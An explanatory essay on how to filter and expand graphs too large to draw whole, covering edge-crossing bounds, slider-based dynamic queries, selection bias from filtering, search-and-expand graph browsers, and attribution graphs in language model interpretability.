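# Filtering and expanding graphs too large to display whole, from search interfaces to circuit graphs

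## Why are some graphs too large to display, and what can be shown instead?

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Bank accounts and the transfers between them form a graph, and so do court rulings and their citations, or the parts of a computer program and the calls between them. Some writers call a graph a network, a node a vertex, and an edge a link. On a screen, a dot usually stands for a node and a line for an edge. Many graphs have thousands or millions of nodes, far more than anyone can read in one picture, so people who work with them look at a part selected by some rule.

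In a small graph of five bank accounts, A to E, the accounts are nodes and the transfers between them are edges. A pays 500 to B and 40 to D, B pays 450 to C, and D pays 900 to E. Each edge has a direction, from payer to payee, and a weight, the sum paid, though edges in other graphs may have neither. The degree of a node is its number of edges, so D has degree 2 and E has degree 1. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, such as A to D to E. The neighbourhood of A consists of the nodes one edge away, B and D, and a wider neighbourhood includes all nodes within two or three edges. A subgraph is some of the nodes with some or all of the edges between them. Density has several definitions; here it means the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

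### Where whole drawings fail

A drawing of five accounts and four transfers is easy to read, but graphs become hard to read at smaller sizes than one might expect. Shneiderman and Aris (2006), in *Network Visualization by Semantic Substrates*, looked at hundreds of published network drawings and judged that the most successful had 10 to 50 nodes and 20 to 100 links. This was their opinion as designers, not a measurement, but they had specific tasks in mind: counting a node's links, finding the nodes two or three steps away, and tracing the shortest path between two nodes. Dunne and Shneiderman, in *Improving Graph Drawing Readability by Incorporating Readability Metrics*, reduced such requirements to four: every node should be visible, readers should be able to count its degree, they should be able to follow any edge from end to end, and clusters and outliers should stand out.

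Crossing edges are the best-studied obstacle, and past a certain density no layout can avoid them. A graph with n nodes drawn without crossings has at most 3n − 6 edges. Every edge beyond roughly 3n adds at least one crossing, so a graph with e edges has at least e − 3n crossings. *Generalizations of the Crossing Lemma* (Tóth, 2025) reproduces a short argument for a stronger bound. If each node in a drawing with the fewest possible crossings is kept with probability p, and the rest are deleted along with their edges, then on average pn nodes remain. An edge survives only if both its ends do, so on average p²e edges remain. A crossing survives only if all four ends of its two edges do, so on average a fraction p⁴ of the crossings remains. The first bound applies to what is left, so p⁴ times the original number of crossings is at least p²e − 3pn. Setting p to 4n/e, which is possible when e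 is at least 4n, gives a minimum of e³/(64n²) crossings.

*Improving the Crossing Lemma by Characterizing Dense 2-Planar and 3-Planar Graphs* (Büngener and Kaufmann, 2024) has since lowered the 64 to 27.48 for graphs with at least 6.77 edges per node. By this formula, a graph of 100 nodes and 1,000 edges has at least about 3,600 crossings however it is drawn. With 2,000 edges, the minimum is eight times as high, about 29,000. The minimum grows faster with density than with size, because adding nodes at the same density raises it only in proportion to the number of nodes.

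Other defects depend on the layout, but they get harder to avoid as the screen fills. Nodes overlap, so a reader can no longer count them. An edge may pass under an unrelated node and seem to end there. Dunne and Shneiderman mention an experiment with 200 drawings of 42 nodes each, in which the researchers had to throw out the results for seven drawings because edges running under nodes implied connections that did not exist. Labels make the crowding worse, since a node has to be much larger than a dot to hold readable text. Designers then shorten the labels, but unless they first remove shared beginnings, a dozen nodes may all be labeled "Department of".

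To test how large a graph people can read, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, showed 42 graphs to 22 people with a background in computer science. The graphs had between 25 and 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. Participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and give the number of nodes on it, or answer "unsure". They were wrong or unsure more than half the time on graphs with 100 or more nodes at two edges per node, 75 or more at four, and 50 or more at six. At six edges per node and 75 or more nodes, they were right about one time in six, as they would be by guessing. (By another of Büngener and Kaufmann's bounds, a graph of 75 nodes and 450 edges has more than 600 crossings in any drawing.) Pupil size and most of the measures of brain activity rose with the difficulty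 of the task, then fell on the hardest graphs, probably because people had given up.

The limits of 50 or 100 nodes hold for people doing one demanding task on one type of computer-generated graph, without using the mouse to highlight anything, so they aren't general limits. Dunne and Shneiderman cite research in which removing crossings helped people trace edges but made little difference to judging which nodes were important. A drawing that is useless for tracing a path may therefore still help people spot a hub. The 2020 experiment found that features of the whole drawing, such as its size and total number of crossings, generally affected difficulty more than features of the shortest path itself. The graphs weren't designed to test this, but the result suggests that clutter elsewhere in the drawing makes a path harder to trace, and that removing it could help even when the path is unchanged.

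There is little evidence on how well people read larger graphs. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments on node-and-line drawings and found that three quarters used graphs of at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Of the 24 experiments with more than 500 nodes, 20 tested tools for extracting part of the graph, so most of their participants never had to read the whole graph.

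Even a legible overview is sometimes of little use. In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, van Ham and Perer (2009) describe a fraud analyst who wants to understand the connections of one suspicious account, and a programmer who wants to know what will break if one piece of code changes. Neither is asking about the shape of the whole graph. Practical limits can also rule out an overview. The data may sit on a central server and be too big to send to every user, a phone may lack the power to compute a layout, or privacy rules may keep even the designers of the display from seeing all of the data.

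### Three ways of showing a part

One option is to keep the whole graph but change its form. A program can merge groups of nodes into single symbols, though van Ham and Perer complain that the meaning of the merged groups is often unclear. It can also draw a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two nodes are linked. No lines cross in such a table, but paths are very hard to follow. The other option is to leave out parts of the graph, and there are three basic ways to do that.

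A filter hides everything in the graph that fails a condition set by the reader. Shneiderman and Aris suggest, for example, showing only articles from 2002 to 2004, or linking two authors only if they have written more than five papers together, with sliders to adjust the limits. In the bank example, hiding all transfers below 100 removes the payment of 40 from A to D from view. This splits the graph into two pieces and leaves A with no visible connection to E.

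Expansion starts from a single node, the focal node, and grows outward. The reader chooses where to start and which direction to expand at each step, and the program fetches the neighbours and makes room for them. Van Ham and Perer advocate this approach and tried it on a large database of legal citations. A reader who starts from account A first sees B and D, and sees the largest transfer, the 900 from D to E, only after expanding D.

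When a graph is filtered by score, the program calculates a number for each node and extracts the nodes that rank highest. The reader controls little more than how many to keep and perhaps what goes into the calculation. Suppose the score is all the money passing into and out of an account, and B gets 950, D 940, E 900, A 540 and C 450. If the program keeps the top three, the display contains B, D and E, with one edge, from D to E. B seems unrelated to the other two because the display leaves out A, which paid both B and D.

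Real systems combine filtering, expansion and scoring. Van Ham and Perer's program uses a score to decide which surroundings of the focal node to show first, and a filter can be added to either expansion or scoring. But even with only four transfers, the three methods give an analyst different ideas of A's position, though each display is accurate about what it shows.

### Graphs of a language model's computation

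Researchers who study the inside of language models have the same problem in an extreme form. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates, through many layers of arithmetic, a probability for each possible next token. To make this calculation readable, researchers look for features, which are patterns inside the model that are active on some inputs and to which people can often attach a meaning, such as "the word *digital*" or "say the name of a sport". In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the features are the units of an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the output of one type of component in the model, with a penalty that keeps most of the units switched off at any moment.

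An attribution graph describes how the model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the prompt's tokens and the candidate output tokens, plus "error" nodes for whatever the features don't reproduce. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributed directly to a later one. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this by multiplying the source's activity by the strength of its connection to the target, so a feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The edges into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active.

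This arithmetic is exact only in a simplified stand-in for the model that keeps attention patterns fixed. These patterns govern how information moves between positions in the text, so the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone, because an edge records the strength of an influence and not the function that connects the two nodes.

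The number of edges grows quickly because it depends on pairs of features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position. A prompt of 20 tokens then has about 2,000 active features, which make about two million pairs. An edge must run from an earlier layer to a later one and can't run backwards through the text, which rules out roughly half of the pairs and leaves about a million possible edges. Doubling the prompt length doubles the features and quadruples the pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues report graphs with millions of edges for short prompts. Graphs for image-generating models can also be this large. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that in one such model, the median graph for an image target had about 10,000 nodes and 1.4 million edges before any reduction.

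People read only the small part of the graph that remains after a program removes the nodes and edges with little estimated effect on the output, and even that is slow to read. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. The aim is usually to find a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a 2025 review of the field, treat findings from an attribution graph as hypotheses that still need testing.

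The standard test is ablation, which means switching off part of the model, for instance by setting a feature's activity to zero, and seeing what changes. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. Their graph had one route to the answer "basketball" through features for sport and another through features for Jordan. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller effect on the other group, as one would expect if the two routes run in parallel. Such tests help assess faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Matching the output isn't enough to establish faithfulness, because the stand-in model reproduces the original's output exactly on the prompt it was built for but may compute it differently.

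Patel and colleagues examined pruned graphs for 100 prompts of the type "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can answer these by first working out the state (or, in half of the prompts, the country) and then its capital. Features for that intermediate step appeared in 99 of the graphs and were missing from one. A reader can't tell from that graph alone whether the model skipped the step or the features were there but scored too low to be kept. Similarly, the analyst who sees no link between accounts A and E can't tell whether there is none or it was removed. Anyone using a partial view needs to check which conclusions depend on what was removed.

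## How do sliders filter a display, and how well do they work?

In the early 1990s, Ben Shneiderman and his students at the University of Maryland developed a way to search a database by moving sliders and watching a picture of the results change. Shneiderman (1994) called this a dynamic query in *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking* and set a target of updating the display within 100 milliseconds of each movement. The group's main experiments used homes, chemical elements and computer files. These records have no links between them, so they are simpler to filter than the nodes of a graph.

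### One slider for each attribute

Williamson and Shneiderman's *The Dynamic HomeFinder* describes a program that showed homes for sale around Washington, D.C., as dots on a map. The map had sliders beside it for price, number of bedrooms and distance from work, and buttons for features such as a garage. Each control set one condition, and a home stayed on the map only if it met all of them.

One example is a professor looking for a house after taking a job in the area. She sets the distance slider to five miles, asks for at least four bedrooms, and lowers the price limit to $140,000, which would have been enough where she used to live. Too few houses remain, so she drags the limit up to $220,000, and many more appear. Then she clicks "garage" out of curiosity and finds that few houses in her range have one. Sliders let her try dozens of limits in a few seconds and undo any of them by dragging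 back, whereas with a typed query language she would have had to guess at each new limit, getting too many results or too few. She also can't make an invalid query, because a slider offers only values within a fixed range.

Shneiderman found delays of more than two or three tenths of a second distracting. A program can avoid them by using the fact that each query is a slightly larger or smaller version of the one before. If a slider has 100 positions and covers values from 1 to 50,000, the program can sort the records beforehand into 100 buckets, each covering 500 values. Moving the slider by one position then adds or removes one bucket, so the program doesn't have to search the whole database again. For very large collections, the display can show just the number of matching records. *Dynamic queries, starfield displays, and the path to Spotfire* (Shneiderman, 1999) describes this approach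 for NASA's environmental databases.

A HomeFinder user can still end up with an empty map. In *Visual Information Seeking*, Ahlberg and Shneiderman tried to prevent this with the FilmFinder, which displayed about 2,000 films as coloured dots plotted by year and popularity. In what they call tight coupling, setting one control limits the others to values that still have results. After someone picks Ingmar Bergman on the director slider, the actor slider offers only people who appeared in his films. Someone who has asked for films made before 1935 can't select Francis Ford Coppola. Users can also set the actor slider from the results, by clicking an actor's name on a film's information card.

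Tight coupling keeps users from running searches that return nothing, but an empty result is sometimes useful. A fraud analyst may want to know that no account meets two conditions at once, and a missing option on a slider is easier to overlook than an empty screen. Ahlberg and Shneiderman acknowledge that controls may sometimes need to be independent of each other. They present the FilmFinder as a prototype and report no experiment with users.

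Sliders also handle OR poorly. To see homes that are cheap or close to work, a user has to run two searches. According to Ahlberg and Shneiderman, users usually didn't mind, and some preferred it because they could see how many results each search produced. Screen space is a harder limit, because every attribute needs its own control and the display has room for only a few.

### What the experiments found

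Williamson and Shneiderman tested the HomeFinder on 18 psychology students, nine women and nine men, with a database of 944 imaginary homes. Each student used three interfaces: the sliders and map, a commercial program named Q&A that accepted questions typed in English, and printed lists sorted by price, by bedrooms and by neighbourhood. The researchers left out the distance sliders because the other interfaces had no equivalent. Students had four minutes for each of five tasks. If an answer was wrong, the experimenter asked the student to try again and recorded the time only once the answer was right, so mistakes appear as longer times, not as an error rate. The table gives the average times in seconds.

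| Task | Sliders and map | Typed English | Printed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a simple fact, such as the price of the cheapest apartment | 46.3 | 93.0 | 30.6 |
| Find the neighbourhood with the most expensive houses | 72.5 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| Find the cheapest house that meets several conditions | 57.6 | 144.8 | 125.1 |
| Describe the trend in prices across the area | 125.3 | 227.9 | 193.4 |
| Find exceptions to a trend, such as large but cheap homes | 58.8 | 189.9 | 135.8 |

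The sliders had a clear advantage in the last three tasks. On the neighbourhood question, the differences weren't statistically significant. On the simplest question, the printed lists had the best average, presumably because the cheapest apartment was near the top of the list sorted by price. Williamson and Shneiderman write that the sliders were significantly faster than both alternatives on all but one task. In a later summary, Shneiderman claims this only for the three hardest tasks, which fits the figures better.

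More than half of the students ran out of time on the trend question with Q&A, while all but one finished it with the sliders. Much of the trouble came from how Q&A handled English. Students who typed "cheaper" when they meant "cheapest" got a list of every house below the average price, and to correct a typing error they had to retype the whole question. Today's language models handle such mistakes easily, so the comparison is a poor guide to typed search now. The students rated the sliders at 110 out of 140, the printed lists at 84 and Q&A at 68.

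This experiment can't separate the effect of the sliders from that of the map, which the other two interfaces lacked. *Dynamic Queries for Information Exploration*, by Ahlberg, Williamson and Shneiderman, measures the two effects separately, using the periodic table instead of a map. Eighteen chemistry students answered questions with three interfaces. The first had sliders and a periodic table that highlighted the matching elements, the second had the same table but required typed numbers, and the third combined typed numbers with a plain list of results. The average total times for five tasks were 412, 710 and 1,094 seconds, respectively. The highlighted table therefore saved about 380 seconds, and the sliders saved about 300 more.

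The sliders made no significant difference to two of the five tasks, one of which was finding a trend. The students rated the two interfaces with the picture about equally. The benefit of immediate feedback was clearest in a task where students had to notice which element changed colour first. Beginners who had to type looked down at the keyboard to press return, and the change had happened by the time they looked up.

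Liao, Osada and Shneiderman, in *Browsing Unix Directories With Dynamic Queries*, gave 18 people sliders for the age and size of files and compared three ways of showing the result. The program hid the files that didn't match, faded them to light yellow, or put an asterisk beside those that did. With about 60 files, which filled two screens, ten tasks took 339 seconds on average with hiding, 456 with fading and 520 with asterisks. With about 30 files, which fitted on one screen, there was almost no significant difference. Error rates were 1.32% with hiding, 1.84% with fading and 3.05% with asterisks, and people rated all three versions about equally.

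Hiding probably helped because it saved scrolling. But it made the list jump about so unpleasantly that the researchers broke the rule of continuous updating and made the program wait until the user let go of the mouse. None of the three versions was much use for estimating the average file size. Most people moved the slider around for a while, then gave up and guessed.

Eighteen people, each trying every interface, are enough to detect a large effect, such as halving the time a task takes, but too few to show that two interfaces are equally good. The laboratory that designed the sliders also ran all three experiments. These used fewer than a thousand records and mostly short tasks with known answers. The results are good evidence that sliders help beginners find items that meet several conditions. They don't show whether people draw sound conclusions from a filtered display, which is the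 greater worry with graphs.

### When the records are nodes

When the HomeFinder hides a house, every other house keeps its price, number of bedrooms and place on the map. But hiding a node in a graph also removes its edges and every path through it, which changes how the remaining nodes are connected.

In the earlier example of five bank accounts, A pays B and D, B pays C, and D pays E. Suppose that D is one year old and the others are at least five. An analyst who wants to see established accounts sets a slider to a minimum age of two years. This removes D and the transfers from A to D and from D to E. E passes the filter, but its degree falls from 1 to 0, so it looks like an account that has no dealings with anyone. The analyst could instead filter the transfers, or dim D without removing it.

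| What the analyst does | Accounts on screen | Transfers on screen | Path from A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides accounts under two years old | A, B, C, E | A to B, B to C | Gone, and E stands alone |
| Hides transfers under 100 | All five | A to B, B to C, D to E | Gone, but D and E are still linked |
| Dims accounts under two years old | All five, D faint | All four, two of them faint | Still visible |

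Filtering nodes makes sense when the analyst is sure the hidden accounts don't matter to the question, even as intermediaries. Filtering edges keeps every account in view, but in a large graph it can leave hundreds of unconnected dots, and the result depends heavily on the limit the analyst sets. Dimming is the safest for questions about paths. But faint edges still cross the others, and in a 2020 experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, clutter elsewhere in a drawing seemed to make a path harder to trace.

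The file experiment is no reason to prefer hiding items in a graph, because it saved scrolling only by letting the list close up when lines disappeared. A drawing keeps its gaps unless the program calculates a new layout, and then the remaining nodes move and the reader has to find them again. SocialAction, a program that ranks the members of a social network by various measures and lets the user filter them, avoids this by keeping the layout stable, so users can compare one view with the next (Perer and Shneiderman, 2006, *Balancing Systematic and Flexible Exploration of Social Networks*). Perer and Shneiderman tested the approach in *Integrating Statistics and Visualization* by following four experts who used SocialAction on their own data over a long period. Such case studies can show that a program is useful in practice, but not how much of the benefit comes from filtering.

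In a graph, the order of conditions joined by AND can also change the result if one of them depends on edges. Order makes no difference with homes, because the cheap homes among the large ones are the same as the large homes among the cheap ones. But suppose the analyst wants established accounts with at least one transfer. If the program checks for transfers first, E passes because of its payment from D, and it stays on the screen alone after the program hides D. If the program hides D first, E has no transfers left, so the program hides it too.

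A program can avoid the problem by counting each account's transfers once, in the full graph, and treating the count as a fixed attribute like the account's age. The order then doesn't matter, but the count no longer matches the edges on the screen. Levallois, in a tutorial for the network program Gephi, describes a related problem in animations, where nodes flicker because they have no edges in the period shown. He fixes this by adding a filter that shows only nodes with at least one edge.

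Other network programs offer similar filters. Cytoscape's filters select the matching items, and the user can then decide what to do with the rest. The program's manual chapter *Finding and Filtering Nodes and Edges* gives the example of finding edges with a weight between 0 and 5.5. According to Knotviz's *Filter* page, its filter removes nodes and their edges from view. Its separate search function dims whatever doesn't match and leaves it in place. Some attribution graph viewers also have a slider that controls how much of the graph to keep.

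### Side effects on other attributes

A filter can mislead even when the data has no edges. *Adaptive Contextualization* (Gotz, Sun and Cao, 2016) studies this problem in medical records, where researchers apply one filter after another to select a group of patients. If they keep only patients who take a certain drug, the remaining group may be much older than the original one, even though nobody filtered by age. This is a form of selection bias, because the selected records no longer represent the population the researchers want to study.

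Filtering on some variables can shift the distributions of others, which is easy to miss because most displays show fewer than 20 variables at once. The cancer database that Gotz and colleagues use as their example has more than 100,000 variables and over six million patients. For one breast cancer study, researchers applied criteria on 12 variables and ended up with 2,640 patients. Those criteria could have shifted the distribution of any other variable.

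Gotz and colleagues measure such shifts with the Hellinger distance, which compares the distribution of each variable before and after a filter. For each value of the variable, they take the square roots of its share of the records before and after the filter, and square the difference between the two roots. They add up these squares, halve the sum and take the square root. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. If half of the patients are over 65 before a filter and 80% afterwards, the distance is about 0.23.

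Their program averages this distance over all variables except those the analyst filtered on purpose. If the analyst filters for men, for example, the change in gender doesn't count, but the fall in maternity procedures does. A coloured bar shows the average for each step. The program also ranks the variables by how far they have shifted, which is useful because an average over thousands of variables can stay low while a few change a great deal.

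Someone still has to judge whether a shift matters. In an example from Gotz and colleagues' *Adaptive Contextualization Methods for Combating Selection Bias* (2017), a longer account of the work, ethnicity had shifted more than anything except age. But this was partly a change in labels, with fewer of the remaining patients labeled "Asian" and more labeled "Asian–Chinese".

To test the program, Gotz and colleagues gave 18 people the records of about 30,000 patients, with over 3,000 variables. Nine people used the program with its displays of bias, and nine used it without them. Both groups answered accurately. The group with the displays was significantly faster at two of four timed tasks: comparing two sets of patients on all variables, and deciding which of two earlier sets was more like the current one. The groups did not differ significantly in speed on the other two tasks, which involved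 comparing patients on a single variable.

The participants also rated how representative their final set of patients was, from 1 ("very biased") to 5 ("highly representative"). The average was 1.89 with the displays and 1.69 without them, and the two groups were about equally confident in their ratings. Gotz and colleagues argue that people without the displays risk going ahead with false confidence. These ratings don't support that, since both groups recognised the bias, and the group without the displays rated their sets as slightly more biased. With nine people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. It shows that the displays make shifts quicker to find, but not that they improve anyone's judgement.

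Finding a shift does not remove it. Borland, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting* that an analyst who discovers a large bias can only try other filters, collect new data or give up. Their program can instead give the remaining records different weights, as pollsters do when some groups answer less often than others. In the example of the patients over 65, each older patient would count as 0.625 of a person and each younger one as 2.5, which restores the original even split.

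But if only a few younger patients remain, the weights magnify whatever is unusual about them. The program therefore warns the analyst about poorly represented groups, and the analyst has to choose a few variables to correct. Borland and colleagues assessed the method through a worked example and interviews with medical experts, not a controlled experiment.

All of this work concerns separate patients, but node attributes can shift in the same way. If new accounts tend to make smaller payments than old ones, hiding the new accounts raises the average payment on the screen, besides cutting paths. Weighting the remaining accounts might correct the average, but it can't restore the path from A to E, which ran through the missing node D.

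## How can a reader start from a search and expand the graph outward?

Expansion starts from a single node and adds parts of the graph around it. Lee, Parr and colleagues gave this approach the motto "plant a seed and watch it grow" in *TreePlus*. Van Ham and Perer later developed it into "search, show context, expand on demand". TreePlus used only links to decide what to show next, while van Ham and Perer also use node attributes and the reader's search terms.

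### From a search to a drawing

The reader needs a focal node to start from, but few people know the exact name of the ruling they want in a graph of 300,000 court rulings. In van Ham and Perer's program, the reader types keywords and gets a table of matching nodes. The table lists basic facts about each node and the size of the surrounding piece of graph, up to a limit, so the reader can avoid nodes with no links.

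The reader then drags one of the results onto the main canvas, which makes it the focal node. The program draws a small connected subgraph around it, called its context, which has 25 nodes in one example. It chooses the nodes by a degree-of-interest score, which rises with a node's general importance and its match to the search and falls with its distance from the focal node. The reader can change the weight of each part with sliders. Higher-scoring nodes get larger dots, and nodes that match the keywords get a blue halo.

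When the reader clicks a node, the program adds the N hidden neighbours with the highest scores, and a second click on the same node adds the next N. Adding every neighbour at once could make the drawing unreadable, since the most cited ruling in the legal graph has more than 3,600 citations. With N set to ten, seeing everything linked to that ruling would take about 360 clicks, so in practice readers will see only the highest-scoring neighbours. After each click, the program adjusts the layout and moves the nodes smoothly to their new places, so the reader can keep track of them.

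### Signs of hidden nodes

A reader who sees only 25 nodes needs some idea of where to find more. Van Ham and Perer's program draws links to hidden nodes as lines that fade out. It calculates a position for each hidden node, so lines that fade towards the same spot lead to the same node, and the reader can notice a shared neighbour before adding it. Because the program limits the number of fading lines, it also prints each node's exact total of neighbours. *Networks of Names* (Kochtchi, von Landesberger and Biemann, 2014) prints the number of hidden neighbours instead, so the reader doesn't have to count the visible ones and subtract.

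Van Ham and Perer's program also highlights the directions, usually fewer than five, that lead to the highest-scoring hidden nodes, so readers don't have to open dozens of nodes at random. But the program uses the same score to select the initial context. If the score undervalues the kind of node a reader needs, that node will be missing from the drawing and the highlights will lead elsewhere.

*Visual Recommendations for Network Navigation* (Crnovrsanin, Liao and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that also suggests nodes with no direct link to the selected one. The program places up to eight suggestions in a circle around the selected node, with solid lines for direct links and dashed lines for indirect connections. It bases the suggestions partly on the graph's structure and partly on what earlier users clicked.

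The method was tested on ten days of records from 400 mobile phones used by a fictional criminal gang. A search starting from the leader's phone, number 200, showed solid lines to four phones, including 1 and 5, and dashed lines to phones 306 and 309. Phones 1 and 309 had called the same people but never each other, because the gang had changed phones. One group of phones made calls only on days 1 to 7, and the other only on days 8 to 10.

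The dashed lines helped an analyst ask the right question, since someone following only real links would have had to reach phone 309 through a shared contact. But expansion alone didn't solve the puzzle, because Crnovrsanin and colleagues noticed the pairs of phones in a filtered overview and found the dates by going back to the data. They also admit that the program doesn't explain its suggestions, so a reader can't tell whether it suggested a node because of the data or because previous users liked it.

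### Searching three million citations

Van Ham and Perer tested their program on the rulings of the US federal courts, over 300,000 documents with about 3.3 million citations between them. American lawyers have to know how courts have ruled on similar issues, but the usual legal databases open each cited case in a separate window, so finding a relevant case two citations away can mean checking hundreds of cases by hand. The whole graph fitted in the memory of a laptop. A search took about 15 seconds and producing a new context took up to three seconds, far slower than the tenth of a second that Shneiderman wanted for sliders.

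In one example, an analyst searches for "religion AND discrimination" and picks a 1980 ruling, *Miller v. Texas State Board of Barber Examiners*, about whether an employee lost a job because of discrimination. A graph of all the cases within two citations of it would have 2,345 nodes and 2,847 edges. The analyst instead sees a much smaller graph of the case's context, which includes three Supreme Court rulings on discrimination. One of them, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, doesn't match the keywords or link directly to the starting case, but it is included because it is nearby and many other rulings cite it. Three highlighted lines seem to fade towards a single spot, and when the analyst follows them, two more Supreme Court rulings on discrimination appear.

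This is a good result for a newcomer, but the score favours Supreme Court cases with many citations, which an employment lawyer probably already knows. Van Ham and Perer, who are not lawyers, don't report checking whether the context left out less famous cases that mattered more.

The context can also explain a puzzling citation. For example, a ruling about a man who sought asylum because of forced abortions in his home country cites a case about illegal stock manipulation. Two other rulings in the context mention abortion and cite the same stock case. By reading them, the analyst finds that they all concern how far government bodies can interpret the law and set rules retroactively.

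An odd shape in the graph can show that a search result is off topic. An analyst who wants cases about biological evolution searches for "evolution", gives more weight to keywords and less to distance, and picks a recent result, *Rockstead v. Crystal Lake*. The program draws a cluster of rulings on evolution and creationism, but the cluster is seven steps from the focal node. The analyst reads the case and finds that it concerns the "evolution of common law". A list of search results would not reveal the mismatch, because the case does contain the word "evolution".

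The discovery depended on the slider settings, though. With more weight on distance, the program might have filled the context with nearer cases and never reached the cluster. An attentive analyst could still have noticed a weaker clue, that few of the nearby nodes had blue halos.

Van Ham and Perer offer case studies but no controlled user test. They call this evidence anecdotal and recommend long-term studies with real experts. They also report several problems with the program. Heavily cited rulings on procedure often appear in the context even when they have little legal interest, so they suggest capping the citations counted towards a case's score at about 1,600. A reader looking for a citation between two particular cases may not find it, because each click adds the highest-scoring neighbours, which may not include the case the reader wants. Users can also find it unclear why the program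 chose those neighbours. Edges are still hard to follow in a dense context, even one of 25 nodes, as in a search for cases about the American flag.

Kochtchi and colleagues found a more severe case of crowding when they applied this kind of score to 47,939 people and organisations named in German newspapers. Searches for Angela Merkel, then chancellor, and Stefan Raab, a television entertainer, produced very similar contexts, dominated by political parties and politicians. Nodes in this network are on average less than five steps apart, so famous names are close to any starting point and probably displaced the people who had most to do with Raab. The researchers got a more specific context by scoring links instead of nodes. Their experiment with 26 people measured how users labeled relationships, not how well they navigated the graph.

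### Tests with users

TreePlus has better experimental support. It draws the graph as a tree, with the starting node as the root and its neighbours as branches. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so TreePlus can draw it without crossing links and leave room for readable labels. It hides any link that would close a loop until the user asks to see it.

Lee and colleagues compared TreePlus with a traditional graph display in an experiment with 28 people and six tasks. *Juniper*, by Nobre, Streit and Lex, reports that people did better with TreePlus on most tasks and that most preferred it. They were also more confident in their answers. The advantage of TreePlus generally grew as the graph became denser, which fits the evidence that crossings make paths hard to trace. Because the two displays also differed in layout, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from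 expanding the graph step by step.

Juniper, a later program, also grows a tree from a chosen node, but it puts each node on its own row, with the node's attributes in a table alongside. The table also shows how many links each node has in the full graph and how many of those the tree leaves out. Nobre and colleagues demonstrate Juniper with examples, such as a network of researchers and their papers, but report no user experiment. They considered one but found no comparable program to test Juniper against.

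The choice of root changes which links a tree leaves out. Suppose that in the earlier example of five bank accounts, C also pays E, so the accounts form a ring from A through B, C, E and D back to A. A tree that starts from A branches to B and D, then continues from B to C and from D to E, leaving out the link between C and E. A tree that starts from C includes that link but leaves out the one between A and D.

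Even with the same root, the tree can depend on the order in which the program visits nodes, because a node with two possible parents usually ends up under the one visited first. In Juniper the analyst chooses the order, and one option is alphabetical, so the spelling of a name can affect which links appear. Selecting a node shows the missing links, but someone who only glances at the tree may think two distant branches are unconnected.

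In *Apolo*, Chau, Kittur and colleagues tested a program that starts with one research paper and the ten papers it ranks as most relevant. The reader can add more papers ten at a time, sort them into groups and mark good examples of each group. The program then estimates how relevant every other paper is to each group, so two people who start from the same paper soon get different suggestions. Twelve people, some with Apolo and some without it, searched for new papers to update an existing survey. Expert judges rated what they found, and the people with Apolo found significantly more relevant papers.

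This is more persuasive than a test of speed, because the participants had a realistic task and other people judged the results. But with only twelve people split between two groups, a few skilled searchers could have strongly affected the outcome. The experiment also tested the whole program, including its recommendations, so expansion may explain only part of the result. Kairam's *Refinery* describes a similar program that accepts several starting nodes at once. Twelve academic researchers used it to browse publications and found valuable new material even in fields they knew well.

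The largest study, *Evaluation of ARGO SCHOLAR with Observational Study* by Li, Yang and colleagues, measured only participants' opinions. It asked 122 people with at least a year of research experience to build a network of at least ten relevant papers on a topic of their choice. They spent at least ten minutes adding papers through keyword searches, citations and references. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the program 4.48 for helping them find related work, 4.30 for helping them understand how papers were connected, and 3.74 for ease of use. The menu for expanding the network got 4.64, the highest rating of any feature.

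Li and colleagues conclude that expansion works well across many disciplines. Participants' ratings show that researchers from many fields liked it, but nobody used a different tool for comparison and no expert checked the papers. Participants who missed an important group of papers had no reason to lower their ratings, because they didn't know they had missed it.

### How the starting point affects the result

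In the original bank example, without the payment from C to E, an analyst who starts from A can find the largest transfer, from D to E, with one click. An analyst who starts from C sees only B at first and has to expand B, then A, then D. Many people would stop before the third click, especially if the payments along the way looked ordinary.

The order of clicks also matters when each click adds only the top few neighbours. Suppose nodes X and Y are on the screen, and clicking a node adds its highest-scoring hidden neighbour. X has hidden neighbours H and P, Y has H and Q, and H has the highest score. If the reader clicks X and then Y, the first click adds H and the second adds Q, because H is already there. If the reader clicks Y and then X, the clicks add H and P. A reader who sees only one of these drawings can't tell that the other was possible.

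Fading lines and neighbour counts help only at the edge of the drawing. The analyst who starts from C can see that B has another neighbour, but can't see that D and E exist. There might be one more account beyond A, or ten thousand. A part of the graph with no path to C would never appear, however often the analyst clicked. A filter can also hide things, but its setting stays on the screen, where a reader can see and change it. An expanded graph usually has no similar record of what the analyst didn't expand.

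The data may also limit what a reader can reach by expanding the graph. For the main example in *Apolo*, Chau and colleagues collected about 83,000 articles by following citations up to three steps from a single paper. A relevant article four steps away wasn't in the database, so a reader couldn't have reached it. Juniper's search for the shortest path between two nodes considers only the part of the graph on display, so it can miss a shorter path through nodes that the analyst hasn't added.

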